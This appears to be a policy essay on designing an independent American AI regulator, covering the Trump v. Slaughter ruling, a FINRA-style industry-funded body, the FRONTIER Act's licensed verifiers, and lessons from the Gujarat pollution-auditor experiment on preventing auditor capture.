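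Access to models is another difficulty. After the American government restricted the export of Anthropic's Mythos, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). An EU official said this could happen again. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. These will help only if developers and the American government give it access to the models.

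## Proposals for an American AI regulator at arm's length from politicians

European commissioners may not take instructions from any government, which gives the EU's AI Office some distance from national politics. Congress can no longer give an American enforcer similar distance from the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. President Trump had fired its two Democratic members in March 2025 because they didn't fit his priorities, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies.

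Advocates of an AI regulator at arm's length from politicians now need another way to create one. One proposal is a private regulator that the industry pays for, and another is a system for licensing private firms to check developers' safety work. Other advocates of regulation would accept presidential control to get a public agency that can block a dangerous model.

### What Congress can still protect

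The Court reasoned that whoever enforces federal law must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The trade commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counts these as executive power. An AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power too. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the dissent lists the nuclear, energy and securities regulators among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt.

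The ruling affects each part of insulation differently:

- dismissal: Congress can't protect the heads of an agency that exercises executive power. The Federal Reserve is the likely exception. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reads a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding a narrow protection based on the long tradition of independent monetary policy, but the National Law Review thinks the question isn't fully settled.
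- term: a statute can still set a seven-year term, but the president can end it early. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, expects lawsuits against fixed terms themselves.
- appointment: no more than three of the five trade commissioners may belong to one party. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) warns that this rule may mean little in practice. After the 2025 dismissals, the commission had two members left, both Republicans.
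- budget: the case was about dismissal, so Congress can presumably still fund a regulator through a levy. In 2024 the Court upheld the consumer finance bureau's funding from outside the yearly budget.
- reporting line: a statute can require an agency to send its findings straight to Congress or publish them, but a director may hesitate to release a report that could cost her the job.

The Court also doubted that insulated agencies are as independent of politics as they appear. It quoted an earlier opinion that freedom from presidential oversight often leads only to "increased subservience to congressional direction". If that is right, protecting regulators from dismissal shifts influence over them from the president to Congress, which a company with allies on the relevant congressional committee may prefer.

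Some room remains for bodies that exercise no executive power. A laboratory that tested models and published the results, without making rules or punishing anyone, might qualify, although the Court didn't say where the boundary lies. It would be protected but couldn't stop a release. That could suit the division of labour that Alesina and Tabellini's criteria suggested, as long as the government couldn't suppress the results.

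An essay in Lawfare argues instead that the *Slaughter* ruling makes private regulators more attractive, because they add a layer between AI policy and the president while a federal agency remains the final check. The ruling doesn't stop states from protecting their own regulators, since it concerns the federal constitution.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a private AI regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

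Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the body would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. According to SiliconANGLE, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source projects would sit on the board, while companies would supply most of the computing equipment and technical staff. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

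Much of the industry liked the idea. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised the idea. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told the president that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which the treasury secretary had helped develop. Companies may welcome such a body because they want credible tests, or because they expect to influence it.

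Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits only partly, because rating agencies competed for customers and a strict one could lose business to a lenient one. A single AI body with a compulsory levy wouldn't have that problem, but during the voluntary phase a developer that disliked a strict test could stop sending its models. The 30-day window resembles the FDA's review deadlines, and a body that depends on impatient companies for money and staff would have reason to finish on time.

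To limit this influence, Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts with separate finances. No industry money would go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. The split targets the channel of influence that experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named most often, because a company that helps choose the tests has less need to influence the results.

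Regulating AI developers also raises a problem that regulating stockbrokers never did. The body would have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it a prime target for spies, and it might need to keep some of its findings secret. Intelligence agencies could then dominate it, and outsiders would have as much trouble judging its work as they now have judging the American testing centre's.

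### FINRA's own record

FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues report a persistent worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from public priorities. Requiring a public majority can't prevent this, because a public member may have investments, clients or ambitions in the industry. EFSA had the same difficulty with the chair of its board.

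Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with the Securities and Exchange Commission's backing. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote this judgement and also cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider system. These are critics' opinions, and although industry influence could explain a weak record, so could a small staff or gaps in the law.

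The evidence is better for the arbitration service that FINRA runs for disputes between brokers and their customers. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines roughly 9,000 securities cases. Both sides receive a random list of possible arbitrators and can reject some of them. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected than those who favoured customers. Brokerage firms go through arbitration repeatedly and learn which arbitrators are friendly, while most customers go through it once. The study shows that a random list offers limited protection when firms can still influence the final choice, though it doesn't show that FINRA's inspectors are lenient.

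The FINRA model also doesn't get around *Slaughter*. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that courts have tied its legitimacy to the securities commission's supervision. The president can now probably dismiss those commissioners. A FINRA for AI might be free from daily political direction, but a determined president could still pressure it through its federal overseer. If Congress created the body without an overseer, courts might strike it down.

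### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill H.R. 9925 would license several private organisations instead of creating one regulator. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees. Unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

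The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the system would work as follows:

1. The commerce secretary appoints an Under Secretary for AI Security, who licenses the verifiers and writes the rules on their conflicts of interest.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety policies are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.
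3. The developer gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier must report any significant limit on that access.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough.
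6. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Sending reports to the developer and the government at the same time is a valuable safeguard, because the developer can't have criticism softened before the government sees it. The public sees less, because the developer redacts the reports and they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

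The bill's main weakness is that the developer chooses and hires its verifier, and so presumably pays it. For the simpler yearly audits required of smaller frontier developers, the bill forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The section on verifiers contains neither rule and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also doesn't restrict developers from replacing a critical verifier with a friendlier one.

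However, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the defect and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it works only if someone discovers the defect. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

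The bill also requires verifiers to make a political judgement. It defines acceptable safety as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A private firm hired by the developer would therefore weigh a new drug or faster economic growth against a small chance of mass death. Alesina and Tabellini's criteria would leave that choice to politicians.

Industry pressure could gradually narrow the law, too. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers it covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, she would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

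### Who could act on a warning

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend work on the model or restrict its use. He must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless he makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

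This would have improved on the June order against Anthropic, which officials lifted after informal talks. Written reasons would make it harder to punish a company for political disloyalty. They would do less to prevent excessive leniency, because nothing obliges the secretary to act on a warning.

The Under Secretary isn't insulated either. The sponsors' summary mentions no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Congress might try to add such protections, since the Court has left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the president could still order the commerce secretary to dismiss the Under Secretary, and fire the secretary for refusing.

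State attorneys general are a better counterweight. Those who opt in would receive the verifiers' reports and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. Voters elect most of them, so the bill adds some electoral accountability without letting any one politician control the verifiers. The companies would also have to win over officials in several states. However, a federal lawsuit would suspend the states' cases over the same violations, so a lenient federal settlement might end them.

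The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require such developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. A single national system would spare developers conflicting demands, but the public would lose the kind of second check that state-chartered banks face.

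### Too few verifiers or too many

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because verifiers would compete to find better methods. But the conservative newsletter *amuse* warns that only a few organisations would qualify. Small developers would then wait months for an assessment, while a company with billions in revenue could keep a verifier on retainer. The newsletter also reports, citing the *Washington Examiner*, that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill.

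This is the kind of capture Stigler described. The bill's thresholds weaken the objection considerably for now, because a new laboratory wouldn't need a verifier until it had spent $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, stresses this point in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The objection would become more serious if customers or insurers began to expect every developer to have a verifier's approval.

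Adding more verifiers would shorten the queue but make it easier to shop for a lenient one, as amuse concedes. It proposes publishing waiting times, testing verifiers' work periodically and giving written reasons for important decisions. The bill requires Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry. The reports would help expose a problem, but, as Bagley warned, Congress may not act on them.

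### A public agency with real powers

Others want the government to do the testing itself. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer proposes compulsory government review of the most advanced models and says private audits alone aren't enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block model releases from the day it opens, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

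After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of any of these bodies. A cabinet-level agency would be the least insulated from the president, because its head would be among the president's closest colleagues. Bernstein might have approved, since the agency would have a political defender. But the troubles of the American testing centre suggest that closeness to the White House doesn't guarantee support.

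Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency whose wider remit would cover safety tests, competition and the protection of personal data. They argue that Congress has spent decades patching old laws instead of building an institution that understands technology companies. A broad remit might also make the agency harder to capture. Bagley expected this of a watchdog that dealt with many industries, but the effect would probably be weaker here because the companies that dominate search, cloud computing and advertising also build AI models or invest in companies that do.

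Companies can influence such an agency before it exists by helping to write its statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with legislators. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure and evaluation and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Its standard for blocking a model was so high that critics doubted anyone would ever meet it. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Lobbying for a draft bill isn't capture, but the difference between this draft and Amodei's public position is a reason to judge companies by the text they propose.

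AI developers now face suspicion from both the right and the left. Vice President J. D. Vance said in September that he was uneasy that frontier companies themselves were asking for rules. In the same week Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned readers of the left-leaning *New Republic* not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules could still be good, because a company can ask for a sensible rule out of self-interest.

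### Evaluators with desks at the companies

Amodei has also proposed a step that needs no law. In a September essay, he offered outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He gave METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, as an example. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

David Sacks attacked the plan in a post that Townhall quotes, calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and suggesting that the companies wanted a cartel. Sacks has his own interests in the industry, but it is fair to ask who pays the evaluators and who their friends are.

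METR has said that it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This answers the simplest charge, that developers buy its verdicts. It doesn't fully answer Sacks's objection, because a METR donor could also own shares in a developer. It also doesn't address the shared outlook that Kwak describes, since METR's staff come from the same small community as many of the people whose work they evaluate. None of this shows that METR has been lenient, but researchers could test for leniency by checking whether its findings on Anthropic's models were milder than those of evaluators with different donors.

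Placing evaluators inside the company would make this problem harder. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers will learn things that aren't in any document, which reduces information dependence more than any other proposal does. But she may come to like the engineers and to see their safety measures as they do. Without a law to prevent it, the developer could also revoke her access. If she expects that to happen after harsh findings, she has a reason to soften the report, even if she earns nothing from the company.

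### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of another arrangement, carried out with the state's pollution regulator.

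They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, nothing changed. The other group got a package of reforms:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again, soon after the auditors had visited.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

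Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varies between plants, and the most polluting plants made the largest cuts.

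The reforms were randomly assigned to plants, so this evidence avoids the selection problems that affect almost every comparison of regulators. The reforms also kept the auditors in private business and gave politicians no say over individual reports. The main limitation is that the reforms were introduced together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests how the parts could work together for AI. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $20 million a year, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 40%. Counting only the next year's fees, honesty costs the verifier

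(0.40 − 0.10) × $20 million = $6 million

Honesty costs the verifier $6 million, so if its licence is worth $100 million, it gains from leniency unless leniency carries more than a 6% risk of losing the licence. If officials repeat one assessment in ten and detect half of the lenient ones they repeat, the risk is 5%, which is too low. Repeating one in five raises the risk to 10%, which makes honesty more profitable. Random assignment and a fixed central fee would remove the $6 million cost, so even occasional repeat assessments would be enough.

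None of the American designs combines the three main features of the experiment, as the table shows.

| Design | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who can remove the examiner | Repeat tests by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | A random draw | A central fund | Not the plant | Routine |
| FINRA-style body | The body itself | Developers jointly | The body, under a federal overseer | Undecided |
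| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, presumably | The developer, or the Under Secretary by revoking the licence | If the Under Secretary asks |
| Public agency | The agency | Taxpayers or a levy | The agency, whose head the president can dismiss | Depends on the statute |
| Evaluators inside companies | The developer | Donors, in METR's case | The developer | None required |

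The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring repeat tests, because the Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. But she doesn't have to, and the bill would let the same verifier do it. A FINRA-style body or a public agency would keep each examiner's pay from depending on the company she examines, which is the main benefit of a central fund. Either could also assign examiners at random.

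The experiment's results might not transfer fully to AI. An engineer can measure smoke twice and get nearly the same answer, but there is no settled science of testing frontier models, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Repeat tests would therefore work better for a narrow question, such as whether a model can complete a particular cyberattack, than for the bill's broad comparison of benefits and risks. Because there are only a few very large developers, a verifier would also keep dealing with the same companies, and its staff might still hope to work for them. Random assignment didn't solve that problem at the patent office.

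Metcalf (2025) argues that existing safeguards against regulatory capture are inadequate for AI. The Gujarat results suggest that part of the remedy is fairly cheap, at least where evaluators can agree on what to measure. Congress could add it to the FRONTIER Act by having the Under Secretary assign and pay verifiers. The bill already makes large developers pay the Commerce Department a fee to cover their registration, and a similar fee could cover the verifiers' work.
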